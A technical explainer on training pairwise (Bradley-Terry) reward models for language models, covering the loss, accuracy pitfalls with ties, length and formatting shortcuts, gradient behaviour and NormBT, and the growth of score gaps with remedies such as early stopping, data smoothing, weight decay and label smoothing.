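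None of these tests will detect that the "chosen" and "rejected" labels are swapped throughout a dataset. The starting loss is still about 0.69, and it then falls as usual while the model learns to score the worse answers higher. Reading twenty pairs is a better test for this error.

### How ties distort accuracy

Engineers usually report accuracy alongside the loss. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher score. A scorer that guesses confidently at random gets the expected 50% on average, but a constant scorer gives every answer the same score, so its accuracy depends on how the code handles ties.

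| How the code treats equal scores | Accuracy of a constant scorer |
|---|---|
| Correct only if chosen > rejected | 0% |
| Half a point for a tie | 50% |
| Correct if chosen ≥ rejected | 100% |

Oprea and Bâra count a pair as correct only if the chosen answer scores strictly higher, and Hugging Face describes its metric the same way, so a scorer that gives every answer the same score gets 0%. Code that picks the highest-scoring answer, and takes the first one listed in a tie, gives that scorer 100% if the chosen answer always comes first. Some code leaves ties out of the count, so the scorer's accuracy is undefined. The loss is 0.693 in every case, so it makes sense to check the loss first.

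Exact ties happen more often than you might expect. A head whose weights start at zero ties every pair, and so does the truncation bug. Rounding also causes ties. *CRISP* trained its reward models in BF16, a compact number format that saves memory. The numbers BF16 can represent are about 0.008 apart between 1 and 2, and about 0.06 apart between 8 and 16. If code stores scores in this format, an untrained model with very small gaps can produce many ties, and its accuracy under the strict rule may be well below 50%. Counting ties separately, or giving half a point for each, removes the problem.

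Even without ties, a scorer that guesses at random rarely gets exactly 50% of pairs right. On 1,000 independent pairs, the standard error of its accuracy is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points, so results between 47% and 53% are consistent with guessing. Ten steps of eight pairs give only 80 pairs, which raises the standard error to 5.6 points. Pairs drawn from the same ranking are correlated, which makes the real uncertainty larger.

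A model with respectable overall accuracy can also still perform at chance on some of the data. Huang and colleagues' one-billion-parameter reward model was right on 62.8% of validation pairs overall, but its accuracy was 77.1% on one batch of labels and 50.8% on another. They called the 50.8% result no different from a coin toss.

### Beating 0.693 with a shortcut

A loss below 0.693 on new pairs shows that the scores carry some information about the judges' choices, but that information may have little to do with quality. Suppose judges choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs. A scorer that always scores the longer answer 0.405 higher gives it a 60% chance of being preferred, and has an average loss of 0.673. This is below 0.693, but the scorer would still rate a long wrong answer above a short correct one.

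*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found reward models that seemed to depend heavily on answer length. On human judgements of long answers to questions, a standard reward model was right 61.5% of the time, and its scores correlated with length at 0.72. When the researchers balanced the training pairs so that longer answers had no advantage, accuracy fell to 52.6%. On technical questions the same change reduced accuracy from 70% to 61.9%, still well above the 50% expected from guessing, so the model had learned more than length in that case.

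In some datasets, length is an almost perfect shortcut. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer output was the higher-quality one in 99.3% of pairs, while human judges preferred the higher-quality output only 66.9% of the time. If the labels had recorded the intended quality, a program that only counted words could have reached a loss of 0.042. The researchers therefore had judges compare some of the better outputs again, with new, longer versions of the weaker ones. They caution that even this does not isolate length, because lengthening a text can also change its quality.

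Like length, formatting can be a shortcut. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines datasets in which one language model wrote all the chosen answers and another wrote all the rejected ones. Length distinguished the two models in some datasets, and in others a simple classifier could still tell them apart by formatting such as bold text. A reward model trained on such pairs could reach a very low loss by learning to recognise which model wrote each answer.

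An engineer can test whether a reward model relies on length by comparing its accuracy on held-out pairs with that of a rule that always prefers the longer answer. If the model barely beats the rule, it may have learned little besides length. Its accuracy on pairs where the judge chose the shorter answer is more informative, because the rule gets all of those wrong. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses a more controlled test based on school mathematics problems. It makes a correct answer longer or shorter without making it wrong, then checks whether length alone leads a reward model to prefer an incorrect answer.

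A longer answer is sometimes better, so length's influence on the score shouldn't be removed entirely. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which two methods of reducing the link between score and length also lowered overall accuracy. On prompts where people preferred the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled.

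## How a training step pushes the two scores apart

Training a reward model means adjusting its weights to make the judges' labels as probable as possible. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood, and the pairwise loss follows from it. Take a dataset of N preference pairs and write g_i for the score gap of pair i, chosen minus rejected. The model gives that pair's label a probability of sigmoid(g_i). If the labels are independent given the scores, the probability of all of them together is the product

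sigmoid(g_1) × sigmoid(g_2) × ... × sigmoid(g_N).

Suppose one judge prefers A to B, a second prefers B to C, and a third prefers A to C. With the scores in the running example, the model gives these three labels a joint probability of 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.881 = 0.471. For 100,000 pairs the product would be far too small for a computer to store, so engineers work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The logarithm rises whenever the product does, so the same weights maximise both. Reversing the sign and dividing by N gives the loss over the dataset:

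L = -(1/N) × [log sigmoid(g_1) + ... + log sigmoid(g_N)].

The average loss for the three labels is (0.313 + 0.313 + 0.127) / 3 = 0.251, where each term in the sum is the pairwise loss of one pair.

*From Approximation to Emergence* points out that minimising this loss amounts to logistic regression on score differences. Logistic regression is the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features. With a linear head, the score gap is w · h_c - w · h_r = w · (h_c - h_r), where h_c and h_r are the hidden states of the chosen and rejected answers. The features are therefore differences between hidden states, and the outcome is always "yes" because the rejected answer's hidden state is always subtracted from the chosen answer's.

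Ordinary logistic regression also adds a constant to every prediction. Adding a constant to the gap here would ruin the fit, because raising that constant would make every label more probable regardless of the answers.

### The loss in one line of code

Lambert computes the loss in a single line of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. With shorter variable names, it is

`loss = -logsigmoid(r_chosen - r_rejected).mean()`

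where each variable holds the scores for a batch of pairs. Computing the sigmoid first and then taking its logarithm looks equivalent, but it fails at large gaps because computers store numbers with limited precision. The documentation for SciPy, a library for scientific computing, shows both ways it can go wrong. At -1000 the sigmoid rounds to 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity, although the correct answer is -1000. At 120 the sigmoid rounds to 1 and its logarithm to exactly 0, although the correct answer is about -8 × 10^-53.

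The error at large negative gaps can wreck a training run, because computing the gradient there multiplies infinity by zero. The result is "not a number", and one such value can spread to every weight in the model. With 32-bit numbers, this starts at a gap of around -100. The error at large positive gaps hardly matters, because the model already fits those labels almost perfectly.

The built-in function avoids the problem by rearranging the formula. The course page ES 667 Interactives gives a stable version for logistic regression in general, which for preference pairs reduces to

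loss = max(-g, 0) + log(1 + e^(-|g|)).

The exponent is never positive, so the exponential stays between 0 and 1. At a gap of -1000, the first term is 1000 and the second is 0.

### How hard one label pushes

To see what a training step does, we need the slope of the loss as the gap changes. Starting from loss = log(1 + e^(-g)),

d(loss)/dg = -e^(-g) / (1 + e^(-g)) = sigmoid(g) - 1.

The slope is always negative, so widening the gap always lowers the loss. Since the gap is the chosen score minus the rejected score, the slope is sigmoid(g) - 1 for the chosen score and 1 - sigmoid(g) for the rejected one. Gradient descent, the basic training method, moves each quantity downhill in proportion to its slope. It therefore raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected score by equal amounts, in proportion to

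push = 1 - sigmoid(g).

This is the probability that the model gave to the outcome that didn't happen.

| Score gap (chosen minus rejected) | Push on each score |
|---|---|
| -2 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.007 |

In the running example, if a judge prefers A to C, as the model predicted, the push is 0.12. If the judge prefers C, the push is 0.88 in the opposite direction, more than seven times as large. Labels that the model already predicts confidently have little effect. It takes about 75 such labels on pairs with a gap of 5 to push as hard as one label on a pair with a gap of 0. The push also can't exceed 1, which limits the damage from a mistaken label. A wrong label on a pair with a gap of 20 pushes hardly any harder than one on a pair with a gap of 5.

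Suppose a program stores two scores as numbers it can adjust directly. Both start at 0, and the step size is 1, so each step moves each score by the push. Repeating the same label for three steps has the following effect.

| Steps taken | Chosen score | Rejected score | Gap | Next push | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.500 | -0.500 | 1.00 | 0.269 | 0.313 |
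| 2 | 0.769 | -0.769 | 1.54 | 0.177 | 0.195 |
| 3 | 0.946 | -0.946 | 1.89 | 0.131 | 0.140 |

The loss starts at ln 2, its value when the two scores are equal. Each step raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the other's by the same amount, so the gap grows by twice that amount. The amount shrinks as the gap widens, so the first step adds 1.00 to the gap and the third adds only 0.35. Without conflicting labels, the gap would keep growing, but more and more slowly.

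When an answer appears in several labels, its pushes add up. Suppose A, B and C start at 0 and the three labels from the beginning of this section apply at once, each with a push of 0.5. A is chosen twice and rises to 1. C is rejected twice and falls to -1. B is chosen once and rejected once, so its two pushes cancel and it stays at 0. The gaps are now 1, 1 and 2, the same as in the running example.

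### One label moves every answer

A reward model has no free scores to move. It computes every score from the same weights, so a step that separates one pair also changes the scores of answers that no judge has compared. Oakland University's *Reward Model Training Demo* makes this visible by replacing the language model with a weighted sum of a few features of each answer. Two features are enough to show the effect:

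score = w_1 × correctness + w_2 × length.

Correctness is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and length is measured in hundreds of words. Suppose answer A is correct and 200 words long, B is wrong and 100 words long, and C is wrong and 400 words long. The weights on correctness and length both start at 0.

A judge prefers A to B. Each weight changes by the push times the difference between the two answers on that feature. The push is 0.5 and both differences are 1, so both weights become 0.5. The scores are now 1.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 2.0 for C. The gap between A and B is 1.0, as it was with free scores. But C now has the highest score because it is long, even though it is wrong and no judge has looked at it.

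A second judge prefers A to C. The gap is -0.5, so the push is 0.622. A is ahead by 1 on correctness and behind by 2 on length, so the correctness weight becomes 1.122 and the length weight becomes -0.745. A, B and C now score -0.37, -0.74 and -2.98, which is the right order. However, the scorer now penalises length, and the gap between A and B has shrunk from 1.00 to 0.38 although no judge compared that pair again.

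Over a whole dataset, these effects average out to a net change that depends on which features tend to go with being chosen. If the weights start at zero, the first step changes the length weight by half the average difference in length between chosen and rejected answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work that found longer answers over-represented among the chosen ones in preference datasets, so this difference is usually positive.

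Training can give length a positive weight even if judges ignore it. Suppose every pair has one correct and one wrong answer, and the correct one is 100 words longer in 75% of pairs and 100 words shorter in the rest. Judges pick the correct answer 80% of the time, whatever its length. After one step on the whole dataset, correctness has a weight of 0.30 and length has a weight of 0.15. The length weight rises to 0.28 over the next four steps and then declines towards zero, because the less common pairs, in which the correct answer is shorter, take longer to have their effect. After 20 steps it is still about 0.09.

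That decline depends on the scorer being able to detect correctness. If length were its only feature, the weight on length would settle at 0.62, because judges choose the longer answer in 65% of pairs. A real reward model is somewhere between these two cases. Length is easy to compute from a text and correctness is hard to detect, so the model will probably still rely on length to some extent after training.

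The weight on length can also end up negative, as it did after the second label. In the school mathematics test from *One Bias After Another*, the correct answers averaged 171 words and their wordier versions 477. Of the five reward models tested, an older one did no better than chance at choosing the short correct answer over an incorrect one, but it usually chose the long version over the incorrect answer. Several newer models, trained on data curated to remove the preference for length, were more likely to choose the incorrect answer when the correct one was wordy.

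The researchers then looked for a direction in the hidden state that separated wordy answers from short ones, and subtracted each answer's component along it. This significantly reduced the bias without lowering accuracy on the short versions. Length therefore seems to behave much like a single feature with its own weight in these models. The same approach worked for expressions of uncertainty, which had lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average when they appeared in correct answers. Flattery of the user's opinions was harder to remove this way.

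### The same calculation for a whole network

A language model has billions of weights and no ready-made list of features, but a similar calculation works for small steps. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies it to a method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For each pair, let Φ_i be the list of slopes of the gap with respect to every weight in the network. If the weights change by a small amount Δθ, the new gap is approximately

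g_i + Φ_i · Δθ.

The loss is then a logistic regression again, with Φ_i as the features and the starting gap as a fixed offset. A step of size η on pair i changes the gap of another pair j by about

η × push_i × (Φ_i · Φ_j).

If the two gaps depend on the weights in similar ways, the product is positive and training on one pair's label widens the other pair's gap, whereas opposite dependence narrows it. The approximation becomes less reliable as the weights move away from their starting values.

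The head can compute a score at any token, but the pairwise loss uses only the score at the last one, so the earlier scores may not be meaningful even though they come from the same weights. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained a standard reward model with eight billion parameters. It ranked 90.3% of pairs correctly when it scored whole answers, but only 52.0%, close to guessing, when it scored the first half of each. Adding loss terms that trained each earlier score to predict the final one raised the half-answer accuracy to 74.3%, and whole-answer accuracy stayed at about 90%. The first halves therefore contained useful information that the ordinary loss had not trained the model to reflect in its earlier scores.

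### Why nearly identical answers have little effect

Setting j equal to i in the formula gives the effect of a step on the pair's own gap, which is η × push × ||Φ_i||², where ||Φ_i|| is the length of the list of slopes treated as a vector. If that vector is short, the step may change the gap only a little, even when the model gave the labelled preference a probability near zero. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, argue that the vector is short when the two answers have similar hidden states.

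For the head, their result is exact. The gap is w · (h_c - h_r), so its slopes with respect to the head's weights are simply the numbers in h_c - h_r. The size of the head's gradient is

push × ||h_c - h_r||,

the push times the distance between the two hidden states. If two pairs both have a gap of zero, but one pair's hidden states are ten times as far apart, that pair changes the head's weights ten times as much. The resulting change in its own gap, counting only the head, is a hundred times as large.

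The rest of the network takes an extra assumption. Let J_c and J_r record how each answer's hidden state responds to changes in the weights below the head. The gradient for those weights is the push times (J_c - J_r)ᵀw, apart from its sign. Xie and colleagues assume that answers with similar hidden states also respond similarly, so that ||J_c - J_r|| is at most L × ||h_c - h_r|| for some constant L. Combining the two parts of the network gives

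||gradient|| ≤ push × ||h_c - h_r|| × √(1 + (L ||w||)²).

This limits how large the gradient can be but does not determine its size. The assumption could also fail, since a network might compute similar hidden states for two texts in different ways, so it needs to be checked against measurements. In a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, the distance between hidden states correlated at 0.93 with the size of the full set of slopes. In a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the correlation was 0.68 at the start of training and rose to 0.93 after some training.

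The researchers also tested the effect on gradients directly. They sorted preference pairs into bins by score gap, so that the pairs in each bin had nearly the same push. Within each bin, the gradient grew steadily with the distance between the hidden states. On RewardBench, a collection of test pairs for reward models, reasoning problems had the smallest average gradients and also the smallest distances.

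Some of these pairs differ in a single decisive detail. In one, both answers are programs meant to find the largest prime factor of n. The correct program checks whether each divisor j of n is prime. The incorrect one checks whether n is prime instead, and the rest of the code is identical. A person who spots the mistake has no doubt which answer is better, but the model's hidden states for the two answers are so close that the label barely changes the model. The hidden states for a refusal of a dangerous request and an answer that complies with it are much further apart, so the label for that pair changes the model far more.

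In an ordinary logistic regression with fixed features, small differences would mostly slow the fitting down. Every pair counts once in the likelihood, and enough steps would lead to the same best fit. But Lambert notes that engineers usually train reward models for only one pass through the data, to avoid overfitting. If a pair has little effect in that pass, it is not used again.

### Correcting for distance

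The remedy that Xie and colleagues propose, called NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by a weight:

weight = μ / (||h_c - h_r|| + ε).

Here μ is a running average of the distance across recent batches, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A pair at half the average distance therefore gets a weight of about 2. Training treats the weight as a constant, so the model can't lower its loss by moving hidden states apart to shrink the weight. At the head, the distance in the weight cancels the distance in the gradient, leaving an update of about push × μ for every pair.

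The running average is necessary because distances drift as the hidden states change during training. After each batch, μ becomes 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times the batch's average distance. Removing the running average from one model lowered its average accuracy on RewardBench from 73.6% to 67.8%, below the 72.2% from ordinary training.

The table shows RewardBench accuracy, in percent, for two base models trained on 80,000 pairs from each of two datasets, Unified-Feedback and Skywork. Unified-Feedback combines several open collections of feedback, while Skywork is a smaller, more carefully selected collection. The result for ordinary Bradley-Terry training comes first, followed by the result for NormBT.

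| Dataset | Base model | Reasoning | Average of four categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback | Gemma 2B | 75.4 → 80.7 | 72.2 → 73.6 |
| Unified-Feedback | Llama 3B | 71.7 → 76.9 | 74.7 → 77.0 |
| Skywork | Gemma 2B | 77.5 → 80.7 | 78.6 → 80.1 |
| Skywork | Llama 3B | 67.1 → 74.6 | 80.3 → 81.5 |

The paper gives 75.2 as the average for ordinary training in the second row, but the four category scores average 74.7, so the improvement is slightly larger than reported.

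Accuracy on reasoning rose in all four settings, by 5.3 points on average, as the explanation predicts. Accuracy in other categories changed less and sometimes fell. For the Llama model trained on Skywork, it fell from 86.0% to 83.8% on ordinary chat and by about one point on safety. Repeating the Unified-Feedback comparison with five random seeds and half the data gave improvements of 5.2 points on reasoning (standard error 2.1) and 1.5 points overall (standard error 0.6), so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

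Gradient clipping, a simpler technique that shrinks any update above a set size, raised the Gemma model's reasoning accuracy on Unified-Feedback from 75.4% to 78.0%, about half as much as NormBT did. Putting all hidden states on a common scale before the head instead lowered accuracy to 73.2%, because this leaves some pairs much closer together than others.

On three harder collections of test pairs, NormBT improved overall accuracy by 1.1, 4.1 and 0.5 points. All these experiments used small models and plain gradient descent with momentum. Large language models are usually trained with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the update to each weight. They do this after the pairs in a batch have been combined, so the rescaling should not remove the imbalance between pairs, but it could change how much NormBT helps.

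NormBT also doesn't distinguish subtle but important differences from trivial ones. One of two answers with similar hidden states may contain a fatal error, or the two may differ only by a comma and the judge picked one at random. Ordinary training gives the label little influence in either case, and NormBT increases it in both. Xie and colleagues used curated data and left out pairs whose answers had equal ratings, which removed many of the trivial cases. On a dataset full of carelessly labelled near-duplicates, the same weighting could make a reward model worse.

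## Deciding how far apart the scores should go

When judges disagree about a pair, the score gap should match how they split. Suppose a fraction p of judges prefer the first answer and the model puts it ahead by g. The loss is -log sigmoid(g) for each judge who prefers the first answer, and larger by exactly g for each judge who prefers the second. The expected loss is therefore

L(g) = log(1 + e^(-g)) + (1 - p) × g.

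Widening the gap shrinks the first term and increases the second. The slope is sigmoid(g) - p, which reaches zero when the model's probability equals the judges' split. Solving for g gives

best gap = log(p / (1 - p)).

| Judges who prefer the first answer | Best gap | Expected loss at that gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.693 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.673 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.562 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.325 |
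| 99% | 4.60 | 0.056 |

In the running example, the gap of 1.0 between A and B is best if 73.1% of judges prefer A. If 75% prefer A, the best gap is 1.10 and the expected loss is 0.562. A gap of 2 would raise the loss to 0.627, and a gap of 5 would raise it to 1.257. At gaps above about 2.44, the loss exceeds 0.693, the loss from scoring both answers equally, so a model that correctly favours A does worse than one that gives them the same score.

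### The lowest loss a model can reach

No model can get a loss below 0.562 on that pair, because the judges disagree. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the expected loss over a whole dataset also splits into a constant that the model cannot change and a second term that grows with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the judges' probabilities and the model's. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. When 75% of judges prefer A and the score gap is 2, the constant is 0.562 and the second term is 0.065.

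A dataset's floor is the average of the floors for its pairs. A useful scorer's loss on new pairs should lie between that average and 0.693. The floor depends on how agreement varies across pairs, not just on the average share of judges in the majority. If judges split 75 to 25 on every pair, the floor is 0.562. If they agree completely on half the pairs and split evenly on the rest, the average majority is still 75%, but the floor is 0.347.

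InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which gives a rough estimate of the floor, the lowest average loss a model can expect to reach on human labels. If judges split in the same proportion on every pair, 73% agreement implies a majority of about 84% and a floor of 0.44. If they agreed completely on 46% of pairs and guessed on the rest, the floor would be 0.37. Other mixtures give floors between these two figures. On such data, a held-out loss of 0.50 is closer to the floor than to 0.693, the loss from giving both answers even odds every time. A loss of 0.30 would suggest that some test pairs had leaked into the training set.

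### Why the gap can keep growing

Most preference datasets record one vote per pair, so each pair's recorded split is 100 to 0. The best gap for such a split is infinite. If a model can fit every vote, it can always lower its training loss by widening its gaps.

Two free scores show how fast this happens. Start both at 0 and let gradient descent move them continuously at unit rate. Each moves at a rate equal to the push, 1 - sigmoid(g), so

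dg/dt = 2 / (1 + e^g).

Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^g and integrating from a gap of zero gives

g + e^g = 2t + 1.

After a while e^g is much larger than g, and the gap is roughly log(2t). Each tenfold increase in training time then adds about 2.3 to the gap.

The last column of the table below gives the expected loss when a second judge votes on the same pair, assuming 75% of judges prefer one of the answers. Two judges then agree with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625.

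| Training time t | Gap | Loss on the recorded vote | Expected loss on a second judge's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.470 | 0.662 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.374 | 0.671 |
| 10 | 2.90 | 0.054 | 1.140 |
| 100 | 5.28 | 0.005 | 1.984 |
| 1,000 | 7.60 | 0.0005 | 2.850 |

The second judge's loss is lowest at a gap of 0.51, the log-odds of 62.5%. This gap is smaller than 1.10 because the one recorded vote may have come from the minority. A model can approach 1.10 only by using other pairs to learn which answer most judges would prefer.

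The same growth occurs in logistic regression when the data are linearly separable, meaning, for preference pairs, that some set of weights gives every chosen answer the higher score. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after t steps the weights then grow in proportion to log t while the training loss falls in proportion to 1/t. A reward model can easily meet this condition. A head with 4,096 weights can fit any labels on up to 4,096 pairs if the differences between their hidden states are linearly independent, and training the rest of the network lets it fit many more. Collecting several votes per pair can prevent the growth, because no weights can fit opposite votes on the same pair, and that pair then has a finite best gap. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a reward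 model, uses the same kind of loss, so its gaps can also keep growing.

### Whether wide gaps do any harm

Wide score gaps do not necessarily make a model worse at choosing between answers. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier for 4,000 passes through its data. Between pass 50 and pass 4,000, its loss on validation images rose from 0.52 to 1.18, but its error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The growing weights increased the loss on the remaining mistakes. The researchers therefore advise engineers to use the error rate, not the validation loss, to decide when to stop training.

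That advice suits someone who only needs a ranking. But a preference model's score gaps are also supposed to be log-odds, and the rising loss is a problem when they are used that way.

When labels are noisy, training too long can also make the ranking worse. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied models with at least as many features as training examples and labels that a logistic model generates at random. They proved that stopping at the right time brings the predicted probabilities close to the true ones as the amount of data grows. If training continues indefinitely, the loss on new examples grows without limit. For a broad class of these problems, any model that fits every training label also needs exponentially many examples to get close to the best possible error rate, while stopping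 at the right time requires only polynomially many.

Preference labels are much noisier than those in standard image datasets, so this result is probably the better guide for reward models. But it assumes fixed, normally distributed features, and the stopping time in the proof depends on knowing the true weights.

Pukdee and colleagues trained four models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different dataset. Each was a linear head on fixed hidden states from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The models' average score gaps ranged from 8.8 to 11.3, but they ranked only 74% to 82% of test pairs correctly. A gap of 8.8 implies odds of more than 6,000 to 1 that the higher-scoring answer is preferred. Some of the errors came from testing all four models on pairs like those in just one of the datasets, but errors were still far too common for gaps of that size.

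The researchers see large gaps as an advantage because a moderate error in the scores is less likely to reverse the order of two well-separated answers. This argument is convincing when the gap reflects agreement among judges, but a wide gap may only reflect how long the model was trained.

### One comparison against a thousand

A single unrepresentative vote can spoil a model even when other data is plentiful. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. A judge prefers the first option to either of the others with probability 0.731. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of the first option with the second, but only one of the first with the third.

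The thousand comparisons give a precise estimate of the first gap. The single comparison produces an infinite gap whichever option wins, and the worse option wins with probability 0.269. In that case, the fitted model places the third option infinitely far above the first.

They prove that for any dataset size n above 500, there is a three-option problem in which the fitted model's expected loss exceeds the best possible loss by any amount you choose, with probability at least 0.09. In this problem, each comparison has a 1 in n chance of involving the third option. The chance that exactly one comparison does so is at least 0.36, and the chance that the third option wins it is more than 0.26. Multiplying the two gives just over 0.09. For a fixed problem, the danger disappears as data accumulate, because the rare comparison eventually occurs many times. It persists in the theorem because the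 comparison becomes rarer as the dataset grows.

In a reward model that scores text, a rare feature would be the equivalent of a rarely compared option. If only one training pair contains an answer in verse, for example, the vote on that pair could have an outsized effect on how the model scores verse.

### Softening the labels during training

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, iterative data smoothing, changes the labels as well as the model. Each label starts at 1 for the answer the judge chose. After each pass through the data, the procedure updates it to

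new label = (1 - β) × old label + β × model's probability,

where β is between 0 and 1. Suppose β is 0.7 and the model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.60 after the first pass. The label becomes 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.72. The best gap for that label is 0.94, where before it was infinite.

For the two free scores, we can work out where this leads. If the label also changes continuously, at rate β, then label + βg/2 stays equal to 1 throughout training. Both the label and the scores stop moving once the label equals the model's probability, so the gap settles where

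sigmoid(g) = 1 - βg/2.

With β at 0.7 the final gap is 0.85, and with β at 0.1 it is 2.13.

When a dataset compares the same two options many times, their scores change faster than the labels, so with suitable step sizes the model's probability gets close to the observed split before the labels have changed much. When two options are rarely compared, the labels soften first and the scores hardly change.

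The method still depends on stopping in time. According to the researchers' analysis, with unlimited comparisons of every pair, the procedure could settle only on equal scores for all options. They tried a variant that can settle on the true scores, but it performed worse in preliminary experiments and still overfitted.

Researchers tested iterative data smoothing on language models, using a six-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and drawing each label at random from its Bradley-Terry probabilities. They trained reward models with 125 million, one billion and three billion parameters on these labels. With ordinary training, the models began to overfit after one or two passes through a dataset of conversations. With iterative data smoothing, the test loss fell and then levelled off. On a second dataset, of summaries, ordinary training harmed accuracy less than on the conversations.

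These results support the method, but the simulated judge follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and people may not. The researchers also found it helpful to return to the best saved version of the model at the end of each pass, so some of the protection may have come from early stopping.

### A single pass and early stopping

Training for a single pass over the data, which Lambert describes as usual practice, also limits the gap between scores. Each label adjusts the scores only once, so a single vote is unlikely to widen a gap much. Labels on similar pairs still add up, so the gap can grow wide where many votes agree.

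Zhu and colleagues analyse a simplified version of this, in which all scores start equal and training takes a single gradient step on the whole dataset. Each option's new score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. If the first option in their example also loses to the third, it has about 731 wins and 270 losses, a difference of +461. The third option has +1, so the first stays well ahead despite the misleading vote. A real pass consists of many small steps, so this explains only part of why a single pass works.

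Training for a single pass also makes the training loss more informative. During the first pass, the trainer computes the loss on each batch before the model has learned from that batch, so the loss is close to a held-out loss. From the second pass on, or if different batches share answers from the same ranking, the loss partly reflects how well the model has memorized the answers.

Early stopping uses held-out pairs to choose when to stop training. An engineer measures the loss on them at regular intervals and keeps the version of the model with the lowest loss. For the two free scores, that would mean stopping at time 0.59.

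*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) applies a similar check to tables of players' scores. The paper attributes a severe failure of the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to overfitting when comparisons are scarce. Its alternative replaces the sigmoid with a fitted increasing curve, but this also got worse after too many updates. The researchers therefore chose the number of updates by ten-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on nine-tenths of the data and tests on the rest.

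The trainer documented by Hugging Face makes three passes over the training data by default. Weight decay, label smoothing and evaluation on held-out pairs are all off unless engineers switch them on.

### Weight decay

Weight decay adds a penalty for large weights. For two free scores, the penalised loss is

log(1 + e^(-g)) + (λ/2) × (r_c² + r_r²),

where λ sets the strength and r_c and r_r are the chosen and rejected scores. The best scores are g/2 and -g/2, and the best gap satisfies 1 - sigmoid(g) = λg/2. With λ at 0.1 the gap is 2.13, and with λ at 0.01 it is 3.92. This is the same equation as for iterative data smoothing, with λ in place of β, so on a pair with one vote the two methods lead to the same gap.

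Weight decay also resembles early stopping. Wu and colleagues compared training for time t with training to convergence under a penalty of λ = 1/t. For a wide range of problems, the ratio of the two weight vectors' lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415, and the angle between them is at most 45 degrees. In our example, stopping at t = 10 gives a gap of 2.90, while a penalty of 0.1 gives 2.13.

In a full reward model, the penalty limits the weights and only indirectly limits the gap. The network can partly compensate for smaller weights in the head by moving the hidden states of the two answers further apart. Finding the right penalty strength therefore requires testing on held-out pairs.

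### Label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces every target of 1 with a slightly lower number, such as 0.9. The loss for a pair becomes

-0.9 log sigmoid(g) - 0.1 log sigmoid(-g),

which is lowest at a gap of log(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20. If the gap grows beyond that, the next step narrows it. The meaning of the setting varies between libraries. Some divide a smoothing value of 0.1 equally between the two outcomes, which gives a target of 0.95 and a best gap of 2.94.

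The method treats every vote alike, so it also shrinks gaps that were already right. Suppose there are many votes on a pair and 75% of them favour A. With 0.9 targets, the average target for A is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, so the best gap falls from 1.10 to 0.85.

Tests of smoothing's effect on accuracy have given mixed results. Xie and colleagues found that it lowered average accuracy on RewardBench from 72.2% to 70.0% for their Gemma model and from 74.7% to 74.4% for their Llama model. They argue that smoothing weakens every update, including the already weak updates on nearly identical answers. This is plausible, since a 0.9 target reduces the push from 0.50 to 0.40 when the gap is zero, and from 0.27 to 0.17 when the gap is 1. Adding smoothing to their distance-corrected loss lowered accuracy only from 73.6% to 73.5%, which also fits their explanation.

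*GRAM* (2025) reports the opposite result for generative reward models, which express a preference by generating text. Ordinary smoothing raised accuracy in two sets of results, from 68.4% to 69.1% and from 82.1% to 82.5%. A modified form raised it further, to 70.6% and 83.6%. The type of model may explain the disagreement, but most of these differences are small. They also concern only accuracy, so they do not show whether smoothing brought the score gaps closer to the right size.

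### Centring the scores

The optional centring term in Hugging Face's trainer pushes the sum of the two scores toward zero without limiting the gap between them. It adds (r_c + r_r)² to the loss, multiplied by a recommended coefficient of 0.01. For A and B, with scores of 1.8 and 0.8, the term is 0.01 × 2.6² = 0.068. Moving the scores to 0.5 and -0.5 reduces it to zero and leaves the gap at 1.0.

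Scores of 50 and -50 would also make the centring term zero, even though the gap is 100. Centring removes the arbitrary constant from the scores, which makes them easier to read and compare between training runs, but it doesn't stop the gap from growing.

### Spotting overshoot in a training log

When the scores overshoot, the training loss keeps falling and the gaps keep widening, but accuracy on held-out pairs stays flat and the held-out loss rises. This happens to the two free scores after a time of 0.59. Their accuracy on a second judge's votes stays at 62.5%, while the expected loss on those votes climbs from 0.662 to 2.850.

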